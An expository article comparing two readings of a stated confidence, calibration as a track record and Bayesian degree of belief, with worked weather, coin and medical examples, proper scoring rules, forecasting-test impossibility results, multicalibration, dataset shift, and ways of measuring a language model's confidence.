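# Should a model's stated confidence match its error rate? Calibration and subjective Bayesian uncertainty

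## Two things a stated confidence can mean

In forecasting, statistics and machine learning, a confidence is a probability that a person or a computer system attaches to a claim. For example, a weather service might announce a 70 per cent chance of rain, or a language model might answer a history question and add "70 per cent sure". Some people read such a number as a track record, meaning that about seven in ten of the claims to which the source gives 70 per cent turn out to be true. If that reading is correct, statisticians call the source calibrated. Others take the number to mean that the source's evidence supports this particular claim fairly strongly but far from conclusively. On this reading, the number is a degree of belief, a concept from the Bayesian tradition in statistics and philosophy. A good forecaster's numbers often fit both readings, so people seldom say which one they mean.

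### The track record

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases to which the forecaster gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. In symbols:

P(event | stated p) = p, for every p that the forecaster uses.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid gives the example that 30 per cent of the events assigned a probability of 30 per cent should occur in the long run. For a system that sorts images or answers questions, the event is usually that its answer is correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues expect 80 of 100 predictions to be correct when each has a confidence of 0.8.

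The formula conditions only on the stated number, not on details such as the air pressure that day or the wording of the question. Calibration therefore concerns an average over every case that received the same number, and a single forecast can be far off without violating it.

Evaluators might, for example, measure the calibration of a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on five days and a 70 per cent chance on five others.

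| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10 points |
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. This forecaster's two points are (0.3, 0.2), below the line, and (0.7, 0.8), above it. In the technical literature, points below the line are overconfident and points above it are underconfident, so this forecaster is overconfident at 0.3 and underconfident at 0.7. That usage is narrower than the everyday one, in which a person is overconfident about a particular decision.

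Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Real systems produce numbers like 0.683 and 0.691, which rarely repeat, so evaluators group nearby values into bins. They compare the mean confidence in each bin with the fraction of events that happened, then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the cases. The result is usually called expected calibration error (ECE). For the ten days, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

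The error of 0.1 may be misleading because it depends on the choice of bins and comes from a small sample. If the evaluator had put all ten days into one bin, the mean forecast and the rain frequency would both be 50 per cent, and the error would be zero. Five days can yield a frequency of 60 or 80 per cent but never 70, so even a flawless forecaster who said 70 per cent five times would show a gap of at least ten points. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE estimates are statistically biased and depend on binning choices that researchers rarely justify. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each.

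A user might also want discrimination, which is how well stated probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true case received a higher number than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. The ten days contain five rainy and five dry ones, which makes 25 pairs. The rainy day has the higher forecast in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the dry day has the higher forecast in 1, so AUROC is 20/25, or 0.8. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so if the forecaster had said 80 and 90 per cent in place of 30 and 70, it would stay at 0.8 while the calibration error rose to 0.35.

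The ICLR Blogposts essay *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* uses an image classifier that is right half the time to show that calibration differs from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. One version assigns 50 per cent confidence to every image. It is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers can't help a user decide which images to pass to a human expert. A second version assigns 80 per cent to one half of the images and 20 per cent to the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. A user who keeps only the confident half gets 80 per cent accuracy. A third version assigns 90 and 70 per cent to the same two halves. Its numbers are badly calibrated but sort the images just as well, though the user now needs some images with known answers to find the right cut-off.

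### The state of the evidence

A degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence, is the probability an agent assigns to a claim given its evidence and prior assumptions. It applies to a single claim and doesn't require a set of similar cases. For example, an engineer can be 70 per cent sure that a bridge will survive the winter even if it is the only one of its design.

Even when no frequency constrains degrees of belief, they should at least be coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. No degree of belief is negative, and possibilities that exclude each other and cover everything get numbers that sum to one. A claim gets the sum of the numbers on the possibilities in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates why these rules matter with an agent who is 75 per cent sure of a claim and 30 per cent sure of its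 negation. If degrees of belief fix the prices at which the agent will bet, this agent pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. The argument assumes a link between belief and betting that can be doubted, since a person who hates gambling may refuse a good bet on something she firmly believes. Other defences of the same rules don't rely on bets.

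Coherence is about how beliefs fit with one another. A man in the Atacama desert who is 99 per cent sure it will rain tomorrow and 1 per cent sure it won't is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent, even though it almost never rains there.

Evidence enters through a rule for changing one's mind. The *prior* is the agent's set of degrees of belief before some piece of evidence arrives, and the *posterior* is the set that replaces it. Suppose a forecaster is 75 per cent sure that a weather front will reach the city by morning. If the front comes, she puts rain at 90 per cent; if it misses, at 10 per cent. Her probability of rain is then

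0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

A stated confidence can be a predictive probability, which is the single probability an agent gets for an outcome by averaging over everything it thinks might be true of the source, weighted by how likely it thinks each possibility is. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, but does not know which. If she thinks 90 per cent is the more likely of the two, her weighted average could be 70 per cent, even though she does not believe the chance of rain is 70 per cent in either situation.

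Now she checks the barometer. She expected it to fall with probability 0.8 if the front was coming and 0.4 if it was not, so beforehand four combinations were open:

- front coming, barometer falling: 0.60
- front coming, barometer steady: 0.15
- front missing, barometer falling: 0.10
- front missing, barometer steady: 0.15

The barometer falls. She sets the two "steady" combinations to zero and scales up the remaining 0.60 and 0.10, keeping their ratio, until they sum to one. Her posterior for the front is now about 0.86, and if the barometer is relevant to rain only through the front, her predictive probability of rain rises to about 79 per cent. Bayesians call this procedure conditionalization, and it does not use the record of her earlier forecasts.

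The forecast depended heavily on the prior, though. A colleague who began at 50 per cent for the front would have given rain 50 per cent before either of them looked at the barometer, and he would have been no less coherent. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians require more, typically that an agent spread its belief evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to. Even the simplest kind of learning depends on the prior. After an agent has seen a hundred black ravens and no exception, its probability that the next raven is black can rise or fall, depending on which coherent prior it started with.

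A credence can be about a frequency. In the comments on a post about calibration by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, Daniel Lakeland imagines a detector that sorts photons from a distant galaxy into a thousand bins by wavelength. A Bayesian model with uncertain parameters might assign 90 per cent probability to the claim that between 40 and 50 per cent of future photons will land in bin 30. The range from 40 to 50 per cent describes a rate, and observing more photons can test it. Lakeland argues that the 90 per cent is a credence and that asking whether it is calibrated makes no sense. He is right that this one experiment contains no observable frequency of 90 per cent. But his conclusion seems too strong, because someone who issued hundreds of such ranges for hundreds of galaxies would have a hit rate.

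### A score that serves both readings

Frequencies are used to evaluate a long series of forecasts, while a degree of belief is an agent's internal state. A scoring rule links the two by assigning a penalty or reward to each forecast once the outcome is known. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one it gets by reporting its actual beliefs about the outcome, and strictly proper if it expects a worse score from every other forecast.

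The oldest and most familiar is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose an agent's degree of belief is q and it states p. The penalty it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the agent minimises its expected penalty by honestly reporting q. If q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9, and 0.30 for stating certainty. This result depends on squaring the distance between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the distance itself, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule either, since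 a system can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed such rules both to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology and as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The rules can serve both purposes because q in the formula above has two possible meanings. It can be the agent's degree of belief, in which case the formula shows that the agent expects the best score from stating that belief. It can also be the frequency of the event among cases that received the number p, and the formula then splits the forecaster's average score into two terms. The calibration term is the average of (p − q)² over all forecasts, which is the mean squared gap between stated and observed frequencies. The refinement term is the average of q(1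 − q), which is small when the forecaster has sorted the cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens.

For the ten days of rain forecasts, the Brier score is 0.17. The calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01, and the refinement term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Almost all of the penalty comes from the mixture of wet and dry days within each group, and very little from the numbers the forecaster gave the groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) goes a step further and writes refinement as the variance of the outcomes (0.25, with rain on half the days) minus the part that the forecasts account for (0.09). That paper uses "sharpness" for the refinement term, and other authors use "resolution".

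Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, repeats a comparison from the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. Two forecasters work in a place where it rains on half the days. One always says 50 per cent. The other says 100 per cent on wet days and 0 per cent on dry ones. Both have a calibration term of zero, but their refinement terms are 0.25 and 0. Masnadi-Shirazi argues that a difference like this reflects the evidence the two forecasters have, and that two calibrated forecasters who read the same instruments must give the same number. This argument assumes that different instrument readings always lead to different forecasts. A forecaster who ignores the barometer violates that assumption but can still be calibrated. If the assumption holds, we can learn something from refinement about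 how well the evidence can separate wet days from dry ones, which is close to what people want from the evidence reading.

### Three coins

The difference between the two readings is easiest to see in a simple example with three coins. Coin A is fair, and the forecaster knows it. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, and the forecaster considers these equally likely. Coin C has an unknown chance of landing heads, and the forecaster considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

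The forecaster should give heads on the first toss a probability of 50 per cent for all three coins. For coin A this figure is given directly. For coin B the predictive probability is half of 1 plus half of 0, and for coin C it is the average of all the values between 0 and 1.

Suppose each forecast is about a single toss of a new coin of the same kind, and the supply of coins matches the forecaster's assumptions. Of a thousand A coins, about 500 land heads. Of a thousand B coins, about 500 have two heads, and only these land heads. A thousand C coins, with biases spread evenly over the range, also land heads about half the time. A forecast of 50 per cent is therefore calibrated for all three kinds. The Brier score is also the same for all three, because a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

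The forecaster's answer of "50 per cent" doesn't show that she knows very different things about the three coins. She knows everything about coin A that is relevant to the toss. With coin B, she lacks the one fact that would settle the result, which she could learn by looking at both faces. With coin C, she lacks a fact that would usually change her number but leave the result in doubt. Researchers call doubt reducible, or epistemic, if further information would remove it. They call the doubt that remains about a coin whose bias is known irreducible, or aleatoric.

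The condition about the supply also matters. If a mint shipped only two-headed coins by mistake, a forecaster who expected the usual mixture would keep giving 50 per cent for each new B coin until she learned the results of earlier tosses. Her degree of belief would be coherent even though every toss came up heads.

### Where a language model's confidence can be read

A forecaster predicting a coin flip gives one probability, but a language model's confidence can be measured in at least three ways, which can give different values for the same answer.

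A stated confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to the exact text of its answer. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact text. Long answers get low probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The choice makes a large difference. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

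*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes a deeper difficulty. Token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so if a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when the model has little uncertainty about the claim itself. A model that divided its probability evenly among ten phrasings of "George Washington" would give each 10 per cent. The problem mostly disappears in multiple-choice tests, where the options are given and the answer is a single letter.

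Kadavath and colleagues proposed another way to avoid the problem. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, which can be one the model has just produced, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They then read the probability that the model gives to "(A)", which they call P(True). Paraphrases no longer compete with one another, because the model is assigning probability to a verdict on the answer. P(True) still depends on the prompt. In their experiments with models of up to 52 billion parameters, it stayed close to 50 per cent and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and it improved once they added some.

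A model can also state its confidence in the text itself. When a user asks for an answer and a confidence, the model writes "61%" or "medium", which researchers call verbalized confidence. This is usually all that a user sees, and it works for systems whose internal probabilities can't be accessed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also include behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer, which readers take as a sign of how confident the model is even without a number.

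In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They took the answers of five open models to four question sets and varied only the preceding text, keeping the answers, the models' stated confidence and the right-or-wrong labels fixed. The average token-probability score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so a simple rescaling could not undo the difference. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of context reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower calibration error. A claim that a model "is 70 per cent confident" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how that figure was obtained.

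Verbalized confidence also depends on what the model was trained to match. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state a percentage confidence after its answers to arithmetic problems, and the target was the model's accuracy on problems of the same type. They noted that the training data might attach low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. The low number is accurate as a track record for two-digit multiplication, but far too low as a measure of how well the evidence supports 100 as the product of 10 and 10.

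## The case for matching the error rate

Most people who receive a forecast can't examine the evidence behind it. A commuter who reads "70 per cent chance of rain" on her phone hasn't seen the pressure charts, and someone who asks a language model a legal question can't go through the text it learned from. A number is useful to them only if they can take it at face value. Calibration lets them do that, but coherence alone isn't enough, as the man who was sure of rain in the Atacama desert shows.

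### What a calibrated forecast guarantees

Suppose the commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it causes her 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet causes her 4. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home causes 4p units on average, so she should carry it whenever p is above 25 per cent.

She doesn't know p, only the forecast. It rains on 30 per cent of the mornings when a calibrated forecaster says 30 per cent, so leaving the umbrella at home on those mornings costs 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average, and carrying it costs 1. Carrying it is better, which is also what she would have decided by treating 30 per cent as the true probability each morning. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast. A rule based on the forecast alone chooses one action for each number, so no such rule can do better than taking the forecasts at face value. This holds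 for any costs, so a farmer and an airline can rely on the same forecasts, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what either has at stake.

Foster and Hart (2025) show in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecasting method is calibrated if and only if every user whose gains and losses are bounded has no regret, in the long run, about taking its forecasts at face value. A user's regret is the extra average payoff she could have had by following the best rule, chosen in hindsight, for turning forecasts into actions. The result follows because this regret equals the calibration error of the forecasts when each error is weighted by how much payoff it loses her.

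The ten days of rain forecasts from the previous section show how a calibration error can lead to regret. The forecaster said 30 per cent on five days, one of them wet, and 70 per cent on the other five, four of them wet. The commuter carries her umbrella on all ten days, for a total loss of 10 units. If she had left it at home on the 30 per cent days, she would have lost 4 units from one soaking instead of 5 from carrying it, so her regret over the ten days is 1 unit. A second commuter minds rain half as much and carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 per cent. He has no regret, because the stated and observed rates are on the same side of his threshold in both groups of days.

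A single user does not need full calibration. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), it is enough for the forecasts to be right on average across all the cases that lead her to the same action. Taking the forecasts at face value then gives her the best worst-case outcome of any policy available to her.

Calibration also lets people estimate how well a system will perform without checking its answers. The ICLR Blogposts essay imagines an image classifier that reports a confidence of 0.6 on half of its images and 0.4 on the other half. If it is calibrated, its overall accuracy is

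0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5,

and its owner can work this out before anyone has labelled a single image. If 50 per cent is too low to make money, she can decide not to deploy it. She can also work out what would happen if the classifier answered only when its confidence was above 0.5 and passed the rest to a person. It would keep half of the images and get 60 per cent of them right. The same method works for any loss: calculate the expected loss in each case as though the stated probability were true, then average over the cases.

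The essay's other example is a bank that uses predicted probabilities of default to decide on loans. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. Lending breaks even at a default probability of 20 per cent, since 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.2 × 4,000, so the bank can set this threshold before it sees any applicants. Suppose the model then gives 600 applicants a 10 per cent probability of default and 400 applicants 30 per cent. The bank lends to the 600, expects to earn $500 on each loan, and can forecast a profit of $300,000. But if the model overstates the default risk of the other 400, and only 15 per cent of them would have defaulted, lending to them would have earned $250 per loan on average, so the bank forgoes $100,000 by relying on a miscalibrated probability.

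Jessica Hullman points out that the decision guarantee covers only a user who has no relevant information beyond the forecast, a condition that advocates of calibration don't always mention. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 10 per cent probability of disease to a group of patients, and a doctor treats anyone above 15 per cent. On the forecast alone she would treat nobody. But she can see that half of the patients look unwell, and 18 per cent of those have the disease, against 2 per cent of the others. She should treat the half who look unwell, even though the model's 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Hospitals often keep a doctor involved because they expect her to notice such things. The argument for calibration is therefore stronger when the user is a layperson or an automated system than when she is an expert.

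### Calibration without knowledge

The most serious objection is that a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. She only has to state the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. If it rains on 30 per cent of days in some city and she says "30 per cent" every day, the commuter who relies on her always carries an umbrella and pays 1 unit a day.

A second forecaster, also calibrated, says 10 per cent on three-quarters of the days and 90 per cent on the rest. The commuter now carries the umbrella only on the 90 per cent days, for an average loss of 0.25 a day. On the other days she gets wet one time in ten, which adds 0.75 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.3. Her total loss is 0.55 a day, just over half her loss with the first forecaster. The guarantee holds for both forecasters, but it applies only to different ways of using the same forecasts, so she can't use it to choose between forecasters.

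Evaluators who look only at calibration error have the same difficulty, and a forecaster paid only for calibration has a reason to hide what she knows. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, therefore treats the Brier score and a logarithmic score as its main results and calibration error as a secondary check.

The constant forecaster needs to know the base rate, but in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without it. If she picks her numbers partly at random and learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, she can be calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. The randomness is essential, because the statistician David Oakes showed that an opponent could defeat a fixed rule by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Editors repeatedly rejected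 Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

That history comes from *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), which also gives the shortest proof. Hart imagines a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who controls the weather. Each day the forecaster picks a chance of rain, in multiples of 10 from 0 to 100 per cent, and the rainmaker decides whether it rains. Both remember what happened on earlier days, but neither sees the other's choice for today before making their own. The forecaster tries to minimise the calibration error over a fixed number of days, and the rainmaker tries to maximise it.

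Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. Every day she can calculate the probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10 per cent, so she says 70 per cent whenever the probability is between 65 and 75. If she has said 70 per cent on many days, the law of large numbers keeps the frequency of rain on those days within about 5 points of the average probability. The frequency then lies between 60 and 80 per cent, so her error is at most 10 points. Whatever the rainmaker's strategy, the forecaster has a reply that keeps her error small.

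In this game, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 lets the forecaster replace a separate reply to each strategy with a single reply that works against all of them. This is surprising because the step isn't logically valid in general. Hart's example is that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The theorem says that if a game has two players with finitely many moves, and they can choose moves at random, then any result one player can secure against each known strategy, she can also secure without knowing the strategy. The forecaster therefore has one randomised method that keeps her expected error within 10 points against every rainmaker, including one who studies her past forecasts to embarrass her.

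Hart's upper limit on the time a forecaster needs is about 1,100 days, or three years, for this grid. For an error of 1 point on a correspondingly finer grid, it is just over a million days, or more than 2,700 years. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, found that if the available forecasts always stay some fixed distance apart, a rainmaker can keep pushing the error back up to at least a quarter of that distance, or 2.5 points on a grid of tens. The forecaster must therefore use ever finer numbers to remove the error altogether.

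Hart's proof shows that a suitable method exists without constructing one, but others have constructed several, and the simplest need only a record of past errors. Suppose it has rained too often on the days when the forecaster said 40 per cent and too seldom on the days when she said 50. Today she picks one of these two numbers at random. If it rains, a forecast of 40 makes her record worse and a forecast of 50 makes it better. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel whatever the weather does. The procedure uses no meteorology. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures. Someone who acts on these forecasts also has no regret, so the theorem doesn't refute the decision guarantee, but it does show that a forecaster can meet the guarantee without expertise.

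### Looking for a better test

A cleverer test might expose the ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra's (2011) survey of this research, *Calibration*, describes a town where two dry days and two wet days alternate forever. A constant 50 per cent forecast of rain is calibrated there, even on the odd-numbered and even-numbered days taken separately. But a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry ones will find that it always rains.

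Adding more checking rules of this kind doesn't help the tester. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can eventually satisfy any countable collection of them, including every rule that a computer program could carry out. Sandroni then extended the result to any test that reaches a verdict after a finite time and nearly always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For every such test, some randomised method lets an ignorant forecaster pass just as reliably. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could report them and pass so, by the minimax argument again, she must also have a method that passes without knowing them. Keeping the test secret makes no difference, because a secret test is equivalent to a random mixture of known ones.

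Foster and Vohra also describe several ways round this result. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if she can factor large numbers, and nobody has found an efficient way to do that. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed testing several forecasters together and checking whether each is calibrated on the days when a rival gives a particular number. In a town where wet and dry days alternate, someone who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain fails if a rival says 100 per cent on wet days and 0 on dry days. This test only works if one of the forecasters knows the truth. According to a result by Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, if none of them does, they can all pass with false forecasts.

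*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) redefines an expert as an adviser who doesn't know the probabilities at the outset but knows how to find out more. A client offers him a contract and sees whether he accepts. If experts can learn more, some contracts that all of them would accept put off some charlatans. Otherwise, every charlatan would accept any contract that all experts would.

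Their example concerns a trial with two possible outcomes and two rival models, each of which gives probability 3/4 to a different outcome. To add prices, suppose the client pays the adviser $45 to name the less likely outcome and charges him $100 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks the two models equally likely expects to lose $5, so he declines. An expert with the same belief can run a $5 pilot study that points to the correct model three times out of four. This cuts his chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8, so he expects to gain 45 − 37.50 − 5 = $2.50 and accepts. A charlatan who feels sure about one of the models will also accept. The client can't prevent this, because any contract that charlatans would refuse regardless of their beliefs would deter experts too.

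All these results are about certifying a forecaster without assuming anything about the world. Most users have the easier problem of deciding which of two forecasters is better, and they can do that by comparing Brier scores. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend this comparison as the test of expertise and show a simple way for an expert to become calibrated without losing what she knows. Each time she is about to announce a chance of rain, she replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she had that number in mind. If it rained on 40 per cent of the days when she had 70 per cent in mind, she says 40 per cent. In the long run, whatever the weather does, this lowers her Brier score by at least the calibration term and keeps her sorting of days into wetter and drier groups.

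### Asking for more than calibration

Defenders of the error-rate view can accept all of this and ask for sharpness as well as calibration. A forecast of rain is sharp if it is close to 0 or 100 per cent. In 2007, Gneiting and two colleagues proposed looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score consists of the refinement term alone, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the constant forecaster in the city where it rains on 30 per cent of days and 0.09 for the one who says 10 or 90 per cent. Calibration has to come first because anyone can make forecasts sharper by exaggerating.

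A second proposal is to require calibration within many groups as well as overall. Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent risk of some illness to 1,000 patients, and 200 of them fall ill. If 150 of these are among the 500 men and 50 among the 500 women, the model is calibrated overall but its estimate is 10 percentage points too low for men and 10 too high for women. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues called a model multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, a smoker and a resident of a particular city.

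A standard way to achieve this is to correct the model repeatedly. A program searches for a group and a stated probability at which the observed frequency differs from that probability by more than some tolerance, changes the forecast for those people to the observed frequency, and searches again. Correcting the forecasts for smokers may create a gap for women, so the program may have to return to a group several times. But each correction lowers the Brier score by m × g², where m is the share of people whose forecast changes and g is the size of the gap. For the 1,000 patients, the two corrections together lower the score from 0.16 to 0.15. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end if the program ignores very small groups and gaps. The 2017 paper proves that for any collection of large groups there is a multicalibrated model only slightly more complex than the description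 of the groups.

Multicalibration largely answers the objection about ignorance. The constant forecaster fails as soon as the collection contains two groups with different rates. The randomising forecaster is a harder case, because groups of days are a kind of checking rule, and she can satisfy those without any prior knowledge. But to do so, her forecasts must come to match the frequency of rain in each group, so by the time she passes she has learned every difference in average rates between the groups. Mathematicians only recently began to study how quickly she can do this. When *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) addressed the question, no known method had a total error that grew more slowly than T^(2/3) over T days. That corresponds to an average error of T^(−1/3), the same rate as in Hart's proof for ordinary calibration.

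*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) notes that multicalibration is also useful when many people base different decisions on the same predictions. For example, if "looks unwell" had been one of the groups and the model had been able to record it, its predictions would have been 18 per cent and 2 per cent instead of 10, and the doctor who could see which patients looked unwell could have taken them at face value. Hullman is unsure how realistic multicalibration is for many predictions about people, and it can't cover something that only the doctor sees.

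### Which group does a single case belong to?

A person who asks about her own case may not care about averages over any group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) takes the example of Alice, who wants to know the probability that she will die within the next twelve months. The obvious method is to count deaths among people like her, but the result depends on which people count as like her. Suppose Alice is 60, smokes and runs marathons. The death rate might be 1 per cent among people of her age, 2 per cent among smokers of her age, and 0.4 per cent among marathon runners of her age. All three figures are correct frequencies for groups to which she belongs. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and Hans Reichenbach described it as early as 1949.

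Narrowing the group doesn't solve the problem, because an insurer may have records of only a few 60-year-old smokers who run marathons. Multicalibration doesn't solve it either, because it needs large groups. Two models can both be right on average about smokers and about runners and still give very different estimates for Alice.

Data can, however, limit how widely such disagreements spread. We can't measure Alice's individual probability, but with enough records we can measure the average outcome in a large group and reject a model that gets it wrong. Suppose one model's probabilities are at least 10 points higher than another's for 5,000 people. The models' average forecasts for this group then also differ by at least 10 points, so the observed death rate can match at most one of them. Two models that pass this kind of check can still disagree about Alice, but they can't disagree substantially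 about large numbers of people.

Philosophers disagree about how much the reference-class problem undermines calibration. Defenders of risk scores often say that calibration within groups makes a given score "mean the same thing" for everyone. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that to know that two people with the same score have the same individual risk, we would first need to know the right reference class for each. But if we had a general method for finding it, we could look up each person's risk directly and wouldn't need calibration to reassure us. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem, because different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and a user can choose one that promises calibration on the sets she cares about.

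This reply works well for an insurer, which cares about the total claims from thousands of customers and may need only a method that is calibrated for each age group. It is less helpful to Alice, because errors can't average out over a single life. Calibration doesn't answer her question, though she may reasonably find it reassuring that a policy of acting on such forecasts will, over many occasions, do as well as the forecasts allow.

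### When the mix of cases changes

A forecaster's track record describes only the cases it is based on. One commenter on Jessica Hullman's post observes that forecasts based on yearly weather statistics can be calibrated over the year and badly off in December. A system calibrated in one place can also be badly off when someone uses it in another.

Suppose a hospital calibrates a diagnostic model on patients of whom half have a disease. Of every 100 patients to whom the model gives an 80 per cent chance of disease, 80 are ill and 20 are healthy. Then a public screening programme adopts the model unchanged, and only 10 per cent of the people it sees have the disease. Ill people are now a fifth as common as before, and healthy people are 1.8 times as common. The 80 ill and 20 healthy patients become 16 and 36, so only 16/52, or about 31 per cent, of the people who score 80 per cent are ill.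 *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies this problem, called label shift, in which the base rate changes but the features of people with a given diagnosis stay the same. The screeners can correct every score with the same calculation if they know the new base rate, but otherwise they must estimate it first.

The correction is wrong for other kinds of change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that label shift makes no sense for weather, because today's atmospheric conditions cause tomorrow's rain and not the other way round. In a wetter year, the conditions that bring rain are more common, but the chance of rain under given conditions stays the same. This is called covariate shift. The model that gave every patient a 20 per cent risk, when the true rates were 30 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women, would no longer be calibrated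 at a new hospital where 80 per cent of patients are men, because the overall rate there is 26 per cent. A model that gave men a 30 per cent risk and women 10 per cent would stay calibrated whatever the proportion of men.

Multicalibration can therefore protect a model against some changes in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites work by Michael Kim and colleagues in which multicalibrated models adapted to new populations without retraining, but adds that the guarantee's exact scope under covariate shift still needs a more general treatment. The protection can cover only changes that the chosen groups capture. If the illness itself becomes more dangerous for men, the 30 per cent figure is out of date, and reweighting old cases will not correct it.

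Calibration often gets worse when conditions change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which calibration declined even where accuracy partly held up, though larger models trained on more data tended to do better on both. A large study of image classifiers, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), found that methods designed for changed conditions didn't necessarily improve much on simpler corrections. Combining several models was among the most effective remedies. Improving calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under the original ones, so a developer may have to decide which cases matter more.

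These failures are a problem for the argument about a user who can't see the evidence, since she may not see that the cases have changed either. The label-free estimate of accuracy is most valuable where nobody is checking answers, which is also where a loss of calibration is hardest to detect. The classifier that reports 0.6 on half of its images and 0.4 on the other half will still imply an accuracy of 50 per cent after the images change, and its owner will learn the true figure only if someone starts labelling images again.

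## The case for stating one's own degree of belief

When the images change, the classifier's track record is still evidence, but its owner has to judge how much weight to give it. A subjective Bayesian treats any frequency this way, as evidence to consider in forming a degree of belief. On this view, a good forecast is coherent and uses everything the agent knows.

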